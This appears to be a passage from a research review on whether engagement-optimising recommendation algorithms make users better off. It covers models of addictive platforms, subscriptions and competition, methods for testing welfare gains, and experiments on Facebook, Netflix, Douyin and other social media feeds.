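### Can users teach the algorithm what they want?

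People can try to get better recommendations later by skipping things they would enjoy now. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they would have to think for this to be worthwhile.

One example is a woman who wants calm music while she works, but her favourite singer is more engaging and distracts her. She decides whether to start listening, but her impulses determine how long she continues. The streaming service maximises listening time, so it plays the singer unless she refuses to start listening so often that calm music would produce more listening time overall.

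Say that calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. If she refuses the singer once and the service learns from this, she loses 8 now and gains 2 on each later occasion. She needs four later occasions to break even, so she has to think at least five occasions ahead, counting the present one. In general, if the better content is worth b and the tempting content is worth a, her planning horizon has to be longer than

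b/(b − a).

If the singer is worth 9 instead of 8, the horizon rises from 5 to 10. The formula applies when too few people share her preferences to change what the service plays by default. Someone with a shorter horizon always accepts the singer, and the service keeps playing what maximises listening time.

A "not interested" button can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because it lets her tell the service what she wants without giving up the singer completely. If the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does and pressing the button reduces her payoff by 0.5, the necessary horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. The button helps less when the tempting content keeps her listening for much longer, because she has to refuse it more often. Shirali assumes that the listener knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the service interprets her behaviour correctly,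 so real users may find steering harder.

Some people also deliberately engage with content, or avoid it, to influence other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had done this. In the paper's model, a group of mainstream users can improve recommendations for a minority with very different tastes by engaging with content the minority likes. A platform that maximises engagement also benefits, because the mainstream users in the group engage more than they otherwise would. Users can therefore improve recommendations in this way without giving the company any reason to stop optimising engagement.

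### What competition can correct

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, find that whether competition helps by drawing users from addictive apps to better ones depends on how much spare time people have. In their model, making an app more addictive makes it less worth joining, but makes each extra minute harder to resist once someone has joined.

Suppose a woman has one free hour each evening and would spend all of it on the only available app, even if it had no addictive features, so the company gains nothing by adding them. If a second app appears, each company can take minutes from the other by making its app more addictive. Both do so, and she still spends an hour in total but on worse apps, so in the model she is better off with the monopoly.

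The result reverses if she has plenty of free time. A monopolist then makes its app more addictive until it is barely worth joining. With two apps, she can drop one and keep the other, so each company has to leave her at least as well off as she would be with only the other app. Competition therefore helps users when addictive features mainly increase the total time they spend on apps, and harms them when those features mainly shift time between apps. The harm also depends on people using several apps. If she could join only one, the companies would have to compete to be chosen, and neither would add addictive features.

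When apps compete, one app's users can also benefit if a rival becomes worse. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a case in which one app becomes so addictive that it puts off some of its users, though its sessions still grow longer. A competitor such as Instagram may respond by showing its users fewer advertisements.

### What subscriptions can correct

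A company that charges a fixed fee earns nothing extra from longer sessions, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model it adds no addictive features. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds that when advertising becomes more profitable, platforms have less reason to invest in good content, even if they also charge some users.

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, make a further case for subscriptions. In their model, ads contain real information about products, but some users overestimate how reliable it is. The platform makes the most money by showing these users many ads, and they buy too much. More sophisticated users leave the platform but are still worse off, because the extra demand raises the price of the advertised product for everyone. Competition between platforms only partly corrects this, since users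 who overvalue ads do not look for a platform with fewer of them.

However, subscriptions exclude people who would use a free service but won't pay for it. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users. Hiding 82% of the advertisements shown to a randomly chosen group increased their time on the site by only 6%, so most of them apparently did not mind the advertisements much. In simulations based on the experiment, users responded far more strongly to a subscription fee than to advertisements, and consumer surplus was higher when the platform was free.

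This is a good reason not to assume users would be better off paying. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues held content quality constant, while the main argument for subscriptions is that they would change it. Their estimate of consumer surplus also relies on how people respond to advertisements and fees. If people stay on Facebook partly because stopping is hard, the estimate counts some of that difficulty as a benefit.

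Subscriptions also don't correct the mistaken model. A streaming service that treats hours watched as a sign of satisfaction will still try to increase them, even if it sells no advertising. Anwar and colleagues note that Reed Hastings, when he was head of Netflix, said the company competed with everything people do to relax, including sleep.

### What leaving can correct

Users' ability to leave protects them more than critics of engagement sometimes acknowledge. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody who correctly estimates an app's value can end up worse off than without it. Leaving also protects the people who stay, because driving others away can reduce the app's total engagement. Suppose an app has 100 users with the same v and q as before. W is 1 for half of them and 1.2 for the other half, who have better things to do. As the company raises p, the busier half leave once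 sessions exceed 12.5 items, when the app is delivering 1,250 items in total. If the company keeps raising p, sessions can reach 15 items, but the app then delivers only 750 items to the remaining 50 users.

A company that maximises total use will therefore stop at 12.5 items. The less busy users keep a utility of 2.5, half of what they would get from a feed with no moreishness, because losing the busier users would reduce total use. But a company that looks only at the average session among people who show up will go past 12.5 items and lose half its users. Companies therefore have their own reason to count users as well as minutes, and many do track how often people return.

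The threat of users leaving limits how bad an app can become, but it doesn't push the company to make the app as good as possible. In this example, the busier users get no benefit, and the others lose half of theirs. The threat also works only if people can tell what they are getting. If a user believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she keeps coming back because she expects a small benefit of 1 from each session, but she actually loses 4. Participants in the phone experiment made a modest error in this direction.

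Disappointed customers can leave a seller by not buying again. This should discipline a coffee seller quite well, since customers find out within days whether they like the coffee and buy more every month. It disciplines the seller of a mattress or a wedding dress much less, since that seller may never see the same customer again.

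## How could one test whether a gain in demand is also a gain in welfare?

A test of whether customers are glad they bought something must be able to reveal a loss as easily as a gain.

In an invented example, a shop sells a product for $20, and 100 people buy it each week. An AI system redesigns the product's page, and the next week 130 people buy it. An analyst estimates from how sales respond to price that the 30 extra buyers would have paid $22 on average, so she credits them with a surplus of $2 each, or $60 in total. After a month of use, the same 30 people value the product at only $16. By that standard, each has lost $4, for a total loss of $120.

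A survey of all buyers could easily miss this. If the other 100 value the product at $26 after a month, the average across all 130 is $23.69, well above the price, even though buyers' total surplus has fallen from $600 to $480.

### Why sales cannot settle the question

The analyst's method could not have shown a loss because it is circular, inferring welfare from the same demand that the company set out to raise. It assumes that every extra buyer gains at least zero surplus, because she was willing to pay the price. As long as the price stays the same, any page that sells more will therefore raise estimated surplus. If the AI system tries 10,000 pages and keeps the one that sells most, the estimate will rise whether that page is the clearest or the most misleading.

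Asking people directly what they would pay does not solve the problem, because recommendations can affect their answers too. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports experiments with digital songs. In one, researchers assigned recommendations at random, and these affected what participants would pay even after the researchers controlled for participants' preferences. A random recommendation contains no information about whether a particular listener will like a song, so the change in what participants would pay was probably a mistake.

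However, real recommendations often contain such information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on a film recommendation site. Recommendations there influenced viewing more by giving people information about how well a film would suit them than by making them aware that it existed. Some rises in demand that follow a recommendation may therefore be gains in welfare.

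Two studies of recommendation systems disagree about how far choices can reveal welfare. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) used an experiment in which the furniture retailer Wayfair randomly showed shoppers either personalised rankings or a list of bestsellers. Personalisation made people search more and buy more. The researchers estimated a model of how people search and used it to infer what the retailer's algorithm was optimising. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but by the model's estimate it still substantially increased consumer surplus.

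That estimate also relies on choices. It is reasonable if the ranking changes which products people find but not how much they want each one. This seems fairly plausible for a list of sofas that has been reordered with the same photographs and descriptions. It would be much less plausible if AI had also redrawn the photographs.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of about two million Netflix viewers and declined to draw precise conclusions about welfare. They estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of personalisation it used about ten years earlier. The model predicts behaviour well. When Netflix randomly made some kinds of titles more prominent, the predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual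 ones.

But a model can predict what people will watch without measuring how much they value it. Zielnicki and colleagues' model adds a bonus to a title's appeal whenever Netflix recommends it. Like the lamp buyer's extra $4, the bonus may reflect something true that the viewer has learned, or only the title's position on the screen. They expect higher retention to reflect higher welfare, but "refrain from making precise claims" because different mechanisms would have different implications. Their caution seems right when engagement is the only evidence.

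### Setting up the test

The shop should randomly assign people to the new page or to a holdout group that keeps the old one. It should assign people rather than visits, so that nobody sees both pages, and keep them in the same group until it has measured the outcome. It should also use new visitors, because the page that won among thousands probably owed part of its success to luck, so its original sales figures will overstate its effect. The shop then compares purchases per person assigned, including people who bought nothing.

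Before looking at the results, the researchers should write down which standard of welfare they will use, when they will measure it, and how large a loss would count as failure. If they collect eight unrelated measures and the new page affects none of them, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant is still about one in three.

Anyone testing for a welfare gain also has to decide what to compare the purchase with. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, distinguish an outing that is better than not going out from one that is close to the best a person could have found. If a restaurant across town is worth $15 to a woman after travel costs, it meets the lower standard, but it fails the higher one if she could have gone to a nearby café worth $20 to her. Uğurel and Yabe tested their ideas in a simulation, partly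 because nobody can observe what the same person would have experienced without the recommendation. A holdout group can show this only on average, not for an individual.

The measure of welfare must also be independent of the choice being judged. *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024), a study for the British government, used a simulated headphone shop with 8,009 participants. Before seeing any products, participants said what features they wanted and how much they would pay, and the researchers used the answers to score 432 products for each person. With a ranking designed to serve consumers, 19% of people picked their top-scoring product, compared with 6.6% for a ranking designed partly to raise spending and 2.6% for a random order.

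Human and Jones fixed their standard in advance, but the ranking designed for consumers used the same score, so some of its success was built in. A later question provides a partial check. Among people who had seen the random order and picked something other than their top-scoring product, 70% were willing to switch to that product, even though it cost more. The score evidently captured something these people wanted, but 30% still preferred their own choice.

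A long-running experiment on Facebook comes closer to independence. Since 2013, the company has kept advertisements out of the news feeds of a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) offered users random sums between $5 and $100 to deactivate their accounts for a month, rather than judging the advertisements by purchases or time spent. They told users that some of the offers would be real. The median user with advertisements wanted $31.04 to deactivate, and the median user without them wanted $31.95, a difference that was not statistically significant.

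This measures what Facebook is worth to people with and without advertisements, not whether they benefited from what the advertisements led them to buy. A user who regrets buying an advertised lamp may not blame Facebook, and may still want $31 to give it up. Testing whether the purchases benefited people would require following up on what both groups bought.

### Finding the extra buyers

Welfare is most in doubt for the marginal buyers, who are mixed in with everyone else. Suppose a new page raises sales by 3%, from 1,000 to 1,030. If 5% of ordinary buyers and 20% of marginal buyers return the product, returns rise from 50 to 56. The overall return rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.4%, which a manager could easily attribute to chance.

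With two groups of equal size, researchers can isolate the extra buyers by dividing the difference in total outcomes by the difference in sales:

average outcome for extra buyers = (total in optimised group − total in holdout group) / (buyers in optimised group − buyers in holdout group).

For returns, this is 6/30, or 20%. For the surplus in the opening example, it is (480 − 600)/(130 − 100), or a loss of $4 each.

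The formula assumes that the new page doesn't put off anyone who would have bought from the old one, and that it doesn't change the outcome for ordinary buyers. The second assumption is reasonable when a shop changes one photograph, but doubtful when it personalises a whole list, because ordinary buyers may then buy something different.

For example, *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) found that shoppers at Wayfair were 10% less likely to return a product when they saw personalised rankings. This suggests buyers as a whole got better matches, but it does not show that the extra buyers did. In the example above, better matches might reduce ordinary buyers' return rate from 5% to 4%. The overall rate would then fall to about 4.5%, even if 20% of the extra buyers still returned what they bought.

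Researchers can calculate bounds on the return rate among ordinary buyers without assuming that these buyers are unaffected. The rate is between 2.6% (26 returns, if all 30 extra buyers returned the product) and 5.6% (all 56 returns, if none of the extra buyers did). The page may therefore have made ordinary buyers better or worse off, and researchers can't tell which from the data.

An experiment at Netflix had this problem. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The holdout group kept a frozen version of the recommendation system, while everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. People also gave 0.57% more positive ratings.

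However, people rated a slightly smaller share of titles positively and watched a slightly smaller share for at least half an hour. The extra titles may explain this, since the later titles a person played tended to suit her less well. Bounds that allowed for the extra viewing were consistent with either a rise or a fall in match quality.

These measures of quality were not fully independent either. Some of the improvements changed how much weight the system gave to viewing time and ratings during training, so Netflix was judging the system partly by measures it had trained the system to raise.

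### How many people would it take?

A shop needs about 41,000 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 5.0% to 5.4% at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of visitors buy, it needs about two million visitors per group. If sales rose by 1%, the shop would need about 340,000 buyers per group, because the extra buyers would be an even smaller part of the total.

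Even 41,000 buyers per group would give only a rough estimate of how the extra buyers behave. If their true return rate is 20%, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 38%. The shop could tell that extra buyers return the product more often than ordinary ones, but not whether they do so twice or seven times as often.

Surveys need large samples too, since most people don't answer them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sent invitations to 9.6 million Facebook users. About 1.2 million saw one, and 53,083 gave usable answers. That was enough to reliably detect a difference of $3.18 a month, about a tenth of what the median user wanted to be paid to leave Facebook. If advertisements made each user worse off by $2 a month, or $24 a year, the study would probably not detect it. People without advertisements were also somewhat more likely to respond, which could bias the comparison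 if those who answered differed from those who didn't.

A test would need fewer buyers if it studied the customers whose decisions the system changes most. If the new page raises sales by 30% in some group, and the other assumptions about returns stay the same, the group's overall return rate rises from 5.0% to 8.5%. About 800 buyers for each version of the page are then enough to detect the change. Researchers would have to choose the group before seeing any returns, for instance by using the company's own predictions of who would respond to the new page. The result would apply only to those customers, but they are the most likely to have bought because of the page.

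### Choosing a measure of welfare

No available measure works for every product.

| Measure | What it can identify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Buyers who would rather have their money back | Returning things is a nuisance, and problems may appear after the deadline |
| Ratings | How satisfied people say they are after use | Few people respond, memory is selective, and companies train systems on ratings |
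| Keeping the product after disclosure or use | Whether people still want it when they know more about it | People become attached to what they own |
| Demand for commitment | Whether people want to restrict their own later choices | People who don't see that they have a problem won't ask for help |
| Stated preferences | What people want when they are not being tempted | Answers cost nothing and may describe an ideal |
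| Wellbeing scales | Effects on a person's life as a whole | Small losses don't show up |
| Long-run retention | Whether people keep choosing a service | Habit or a lack of alternatives may keep them there |
| Willingness to pay for another algorithm | How much better people think it is | They may be unable to tell |

Returns miss many small losses, but they limit how large the hidden losses can be. A buyer who values the product at $16 would gain $4 by sending it back for a $20 refund. If packing and posting it seems like $5 worth of trouble, she keeps it. Most of the extra buyers could therefore be worse off even if only 20% return the product. But a buyer who knows what the product is worth to her will return it if keeping it would lose her more than $5.

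Researchers can avoid most of that trouble by letting buyers choose between keeping the product and taking cash. The timing of the offer affects which mistakes they can detect. If they make it just after telling buyers that the photograph was staged, they can find people whom the photograph had misled. If they make it after a month of use, they can also find people who knew the facts but overestimated how much they would enjoy the product. Owners may have become attached to the product by then, but if this happens equally in both groups, comparing the groups should largely cancel out the effect.

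Demand for commitment is a more useful test for a feed or a game, where the main concern is often that people can't stop. Researchers could offer everyone screen-time limits like those in the phone experiment and compare how many people in each group use them. If the new feed raises both viewing time and the demand for limits, there is reason to doubt that the extra viewing makes people better off. The new feed could still be better, because people may also want limits on something they greatly enjoy.

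Long-run retention works best as a test of welfare when people can judge what they are getting. Even then, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it shows only that staying with a service is better for them than leaving.

Wellbeing scales are most useful for services that take up hours of a person's day, because losing $4 on a lamp won't noticeably change anyone's satisfaction with life. For a single purchase, the best of these measures is probably whether people choose to keep the product or take cash after using it for a while. For a feed, measuring both people's demand for limits and how they later judge the time they spent would be more informative than measuring either alone.

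### Would people pay for a better algorithm?

Researchers could also test how people judge a whole recommendation system by offering them a different one at a price. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested how well people can make this judgment. Participants chose from ranked lists of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. Schleef had already measured their attitudes to risk, and so could estimate what each lottery was worth to each person without relying on the choices the algorithms influenced.

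One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost a platform less to provide. Participants knew them only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2, and used each for ten rounds. They then received $1, which they could keep or spend on a better chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for the last ten rounds. A 50% chance was free, and each additional percentage point cost 2 cents.

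In a February 2026 draft with 298 participants, Schleef reported that the algorithm that served the platform led people to choose lotteries with an average payoff about 70 cents lower. People were willing to pay only $0.15 more for each extra $1 of gain from the better algorithm, and Schleef concluded that they underestimated its benefit. They paid an average of 13 cents for the better algorithm, but 88 of them, about 30%, paid to get the worse one more often.

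The July 2026 revision drops the $0.15 result. It leaves out participants with extreme attitudes to risk, and among the remaining 284, the estimated effect of $1 of extra gain is 8 cents, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schleef also shows that nobody could expect to make money by paying. Moving from a 50% chance of getting the better algorithm to certainty cost the full $1 but brought, on average, only half of the difference between the two algorithms. Paying was therefore worthwhile only if the algorithms differed by more than $2 per choice, and they never did. Someone who calculated correctly would have paid nothing whether the better algorithm was worth 50 cents or $1.50 more to her, so one can't conclude from the $0.15 result that people underestimated the gain.

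The experiment still gives a reason to distrust this measure. Participants paid when they had no financial reason to, and how much they paid was largely unrelated to how much they stood to gain. They did this even though they had just spent 20 rounds with the two algorithms, in a setting where only the odds varied. A shopper comparing two systems that rank thousands of different products would probably find it harder to tell which one serves her better.

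A different pricing rule would make the answers easier to interpret. Each participant could state the most she would pay to switch from the worse algorithm to the better one, and the researcher would draw a price at random. If the price was no higher than her maximum, she would pay it and get the better algorithm. Otherwise, she would pay nothing and keep the worse one. Her best answer would be the full amount she expected to gain from switching.

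Researchers could also explain the algorithms to a random half of the participants, to see whether their answers followed their actual gains more closely. But explanation may not be enough. In the headphone experiment, Human and Jones told participants how the ranking worked, and only 40% to 50% said they could recognise it in the list they had seen.

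## What do experiments on social media feeds show?

Social media feeds are convenient for testing whether higher engagement means higher welfare, because researchers can change what people see while the price stays at zero. A feed can raise engagement without making its users better off. They may reply to posts they don't want to see, want posts they don't enjoy, or enjoy a feed that leaves them no happier after a month. Most experiments cover only one of these possibilities.

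### Do people want the posts that engage them?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two versions of Twitter's feed. For each of 806 American users in February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

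Users said they wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small). But they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. In this case, engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and for political posts it was slightly misleading.

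The political posts the algorithm chose were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all posts, the algorithm made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness (by 0.12 standard deviations) and anger (by 0.27). Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since companies test whether users come back.

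The researchers also built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted, out of the 20 or so in the survey. People were bound to prefer this feed, because their own answers determined what was in it, but it wouldn't necessarily be calmer. It did contain less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and it made readers feel less of each. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

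However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. By readers' stated preferences, a more like-minded feed is no loss, since they asked for it. But it may be a loss for public debate, or for readers who would, on reflection, rather know what their opponents think.

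The trade-off may be smaller on a real platform. Choosing ten posts from only 20 leaves few chances to include civil posts from opponents, especially when engagement ranking has picked half of the 20. In a variant that favored the less hostile post when two were equally wanted, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more like-minded.

### Why would a feed promote posts that clash with people's values?

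People on X (formerly Twitter) choose which accounts to follow, but an algorithm influences which of those accounts' posts they see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined that influence. In autumn 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then measured which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

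The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that they were exactly opposite. The average correlation was 0.30 for the accounts people followed and −0.15 for the posts the algorithm promoted, so the algorithm tended to favour posts that fitted people's values less well.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
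|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies to argue with a post she finds offensive, such a system counts the reply as interest and shows her more similar posts. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says more broadly that people engage more with what they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table don't support that.

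The explanation is plausible but unproven. Epstein and colleagues observed behaviour without changing the feed. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the labelled engagement data came from 149 people, so the correlations for replies are uncertain. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). A poor match with someone's values also doesn't prove that she would rather not see a post, since a person who cares little about national security may still want to hear about a war.

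X may since have reduced the problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said predicted replies had been the largest cause of posts designed to provoke anger. X then gave predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this cut such posts by an order of magnitude. If he is right, a company can improve its proxy without giving up on engagement by distinguishing replies to friends from replies to strangers, which often mean different things.

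Letting people choose the values themselves would change feeds much more. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that ranking posts by people's chosen values produced an order almost unrelated to ranking them by engagement. On average, the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't show that people would be better off with the new feed.

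Users also seem to misjudge their feeds. Epstein and colleagues asked participants which values they thought the algorithm promoted, and both Democrats and Republicans believed it matched their own values better than it did. Users who make this mistake are less likely to leave, so the platform is under less pressure to match their values.

### Do people enjoy an engaging feed more?

Judging posts one at a time may miss what a feed is like after weeks of use. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed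 the newest posts first, and a "diversified" feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to constructive posts.

According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement feed showed more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed, even though they rated the content itself as slightly less enjoyable. Perhaps a few infuriating posts are interesting to read but make Bluesky as a whole less pleasant.

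In *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady told Kellogg Insight that the researchers were not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself." That seems to understate what they did, because pushing toxic posts down is a decision about content. The experiment compares ways of ranking posts. It doesn't quite show that higher engagement makes a platform less enjoyable, because people with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the experiment ran during an election, when reading about politics is unusually unpleasant.

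*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* discusses an experiment that found smaller effects from alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. The algorithms reduced political polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on answers to survey questions shown in people's feeds. Engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but not on Twitter, as Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible*. Stafford guesses that Twitter had already made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. That would fit the idea that a company can make a feed so provocative that people use it less, but the researchers say they don't know why Twitter differed.

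People can also enjoy content without feeling that it was worth their time. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually prefer with recommendations based on what they would ideally prefer. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, were less willing to pay for the service, and were less inclined to use it again. A platform that judged recommendations by either clicks or enjoyment ratings would therefore favour the ones that people felt were a worse use of their time.

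### What happens without personalisation?

A chronological feed still shows posts from accounts the user has chosen. On a short-video app, where the system picks nearly everything, researchers can make a more drastic change by withholding data about the viewer. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, people can do this by logging out and watching as guests.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports an experiment in which researchers paid some Douyin users to go without personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app altogether. Compared with users who carried on as normal, those who went without personalisation used Douyin less after the four weeks, felt more efficient at work or study, and had a lower opinion of the app. Those who stopped altogether did not significantly change their use afterwards and reported worse mental health.

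Users spent less time on Douyin after the experiment, even though they had personalisation back. This is surprising if personalisation simply made the app better. People may have lost the habit, or found that they didn't miss much. But the recommendations may also have been worse than before, because the system had gone four weeks without learning from them.

It is easy to read too much into the mental health result. Gao (2022) planned for 75 people per group in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, and groups that small can reliably detect only differences of almost half a standard deviation or more. Significant effects found in such small experiments are often overestimates. The experiment also took place in June 2022, when China still had strict coronavirus controls, so people who gave up Douyin may have had less to do instead.

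The same researchers have run a larger version. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) gives a target of 750 participants and a treatment period from December 2024 to January 2025. According to the plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), participants rated their loneliness, happiness, stress, anxiety, concentration and sleep each week, and were also to say whether Douyin's recommendations had got worse after the first month. Their answers could help test the duller explanation. The registry entry gives no results, and the researchers registered both rounds only after the treatment had ended, so registration does less to stop them choosing measures to suit the data.

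Two studies of less personalised TikTok feeds found similar effects on use but different effects on mood. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 users in the European Union, where the law requires large platforms to offer a feed without personalisation. Switching off personalisation reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 users spent a normal week on TikTok and then a week with a less personalised feed. In the second week, they used the app less often and for less time, and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. Everyone switched in the same week, so other changes that week could have affected the results.

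Personalisation therefore seems to provide some real enjoyment and also cause some of the difficulty of stopping. Estimating its net effect on welfare would require subtracting one from the other, but none of these experiments measured them in the same units. A simple first step would have been to ask the 88 users what they would pay to keep each feed, once at the start of an evening and once at the end.

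Few people are likely to switch off personalisation unprompted. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes an experiment that tells Douyin users about the possible benefits of switching it off and records whether they do.

### What happens when people leave?

If a platform makes people worse off overall, paying them to leave it should make them happier. Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow tested this for Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked 2,743 American users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, ending just after the 2018 midterm elections. Among those who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to leave.

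Leaving Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day. People spent more time offline, including with friends and family, and their subjective wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Afterwards, they used Facebook's phone app about 23% less than people who had never left.

Yet the typical user still wanted about $100 to stay away for another four weeks. The month without Facebook had lowered the amount people asked for by at most 14%, so if they had overestimated how much they would miss it, the month corrected only a small part of the mistake. A better explanation may be that people want things from Facebook that questions about happiness don't capture, such as knowing what their cousins are doing or what is in the news. Whether those things should outweigh a slightly better mood is the same dispute about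 experienced utility as in the lamp case.

A much larger study found even smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and a large team that included Meta researchers studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the others for only the first of those weeks. Compared with one week off, six weeks off improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 52nd.

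Most experiments on feeds could not detect an effect of that size. If the 612 European TikTok users were split into two equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, unless adjusting for people's earlier answers made its estimates much more precise. The experiment did not detect a change in mental health, but the true effect could still be as large as that of leaving Facebook for over a month. The Douyin experiment is larger but will have much the same problem.

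A small average can also hide larger effects on some people. Exploratory analysis suggested that the improvement from leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35, and the improvement from leaving Instagram mainly from women under 25. But a company can't use either result to decide what to do about its algorithm, because people who leave lose messages, groups and event invitations as well as the feed.

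Quitting an app is also different from using it less. The woman with the video app would have been better off watching less but worse off giving it up. The Douyin results roughly fit this pattern, with some signs of benefit from a weaker feed and possible harm from no feed at all. The Facebook results don't fit it, but the studies covered different apps, countries and years, so their results need not agree. The screen-time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested had no significant effect on overall wellbeing.

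### Do some people stay only because others do?

All of these studies paid people to leave while most of their friends stayed. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, first circulated in 2023, that this design can make a harmful product look valuable.

Suppose everyone at a college uses an app. An evening on it is worth $3 to a student. An evening off it while the others stay on is worth $1, because she misses the jokes and the invitations. If nobody used the app, her evening would be worth $5. She would have to be paid $2 to leave by herself, so the usual method measures her surplus from the app as $2. But she would also pay up to $2 for everyone to leave.

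Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they valued TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, and $47 to leave Instagram. They would have paid an average of $28 to have other students leave TikTok along with them, and $10 for Instagram. Taken at face value, the TikTok figures imply that being off the app alone is $87 worse for the average user than being off it together. Judged by how users valued everyone leaving together, 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would be better off if the app did not exist.

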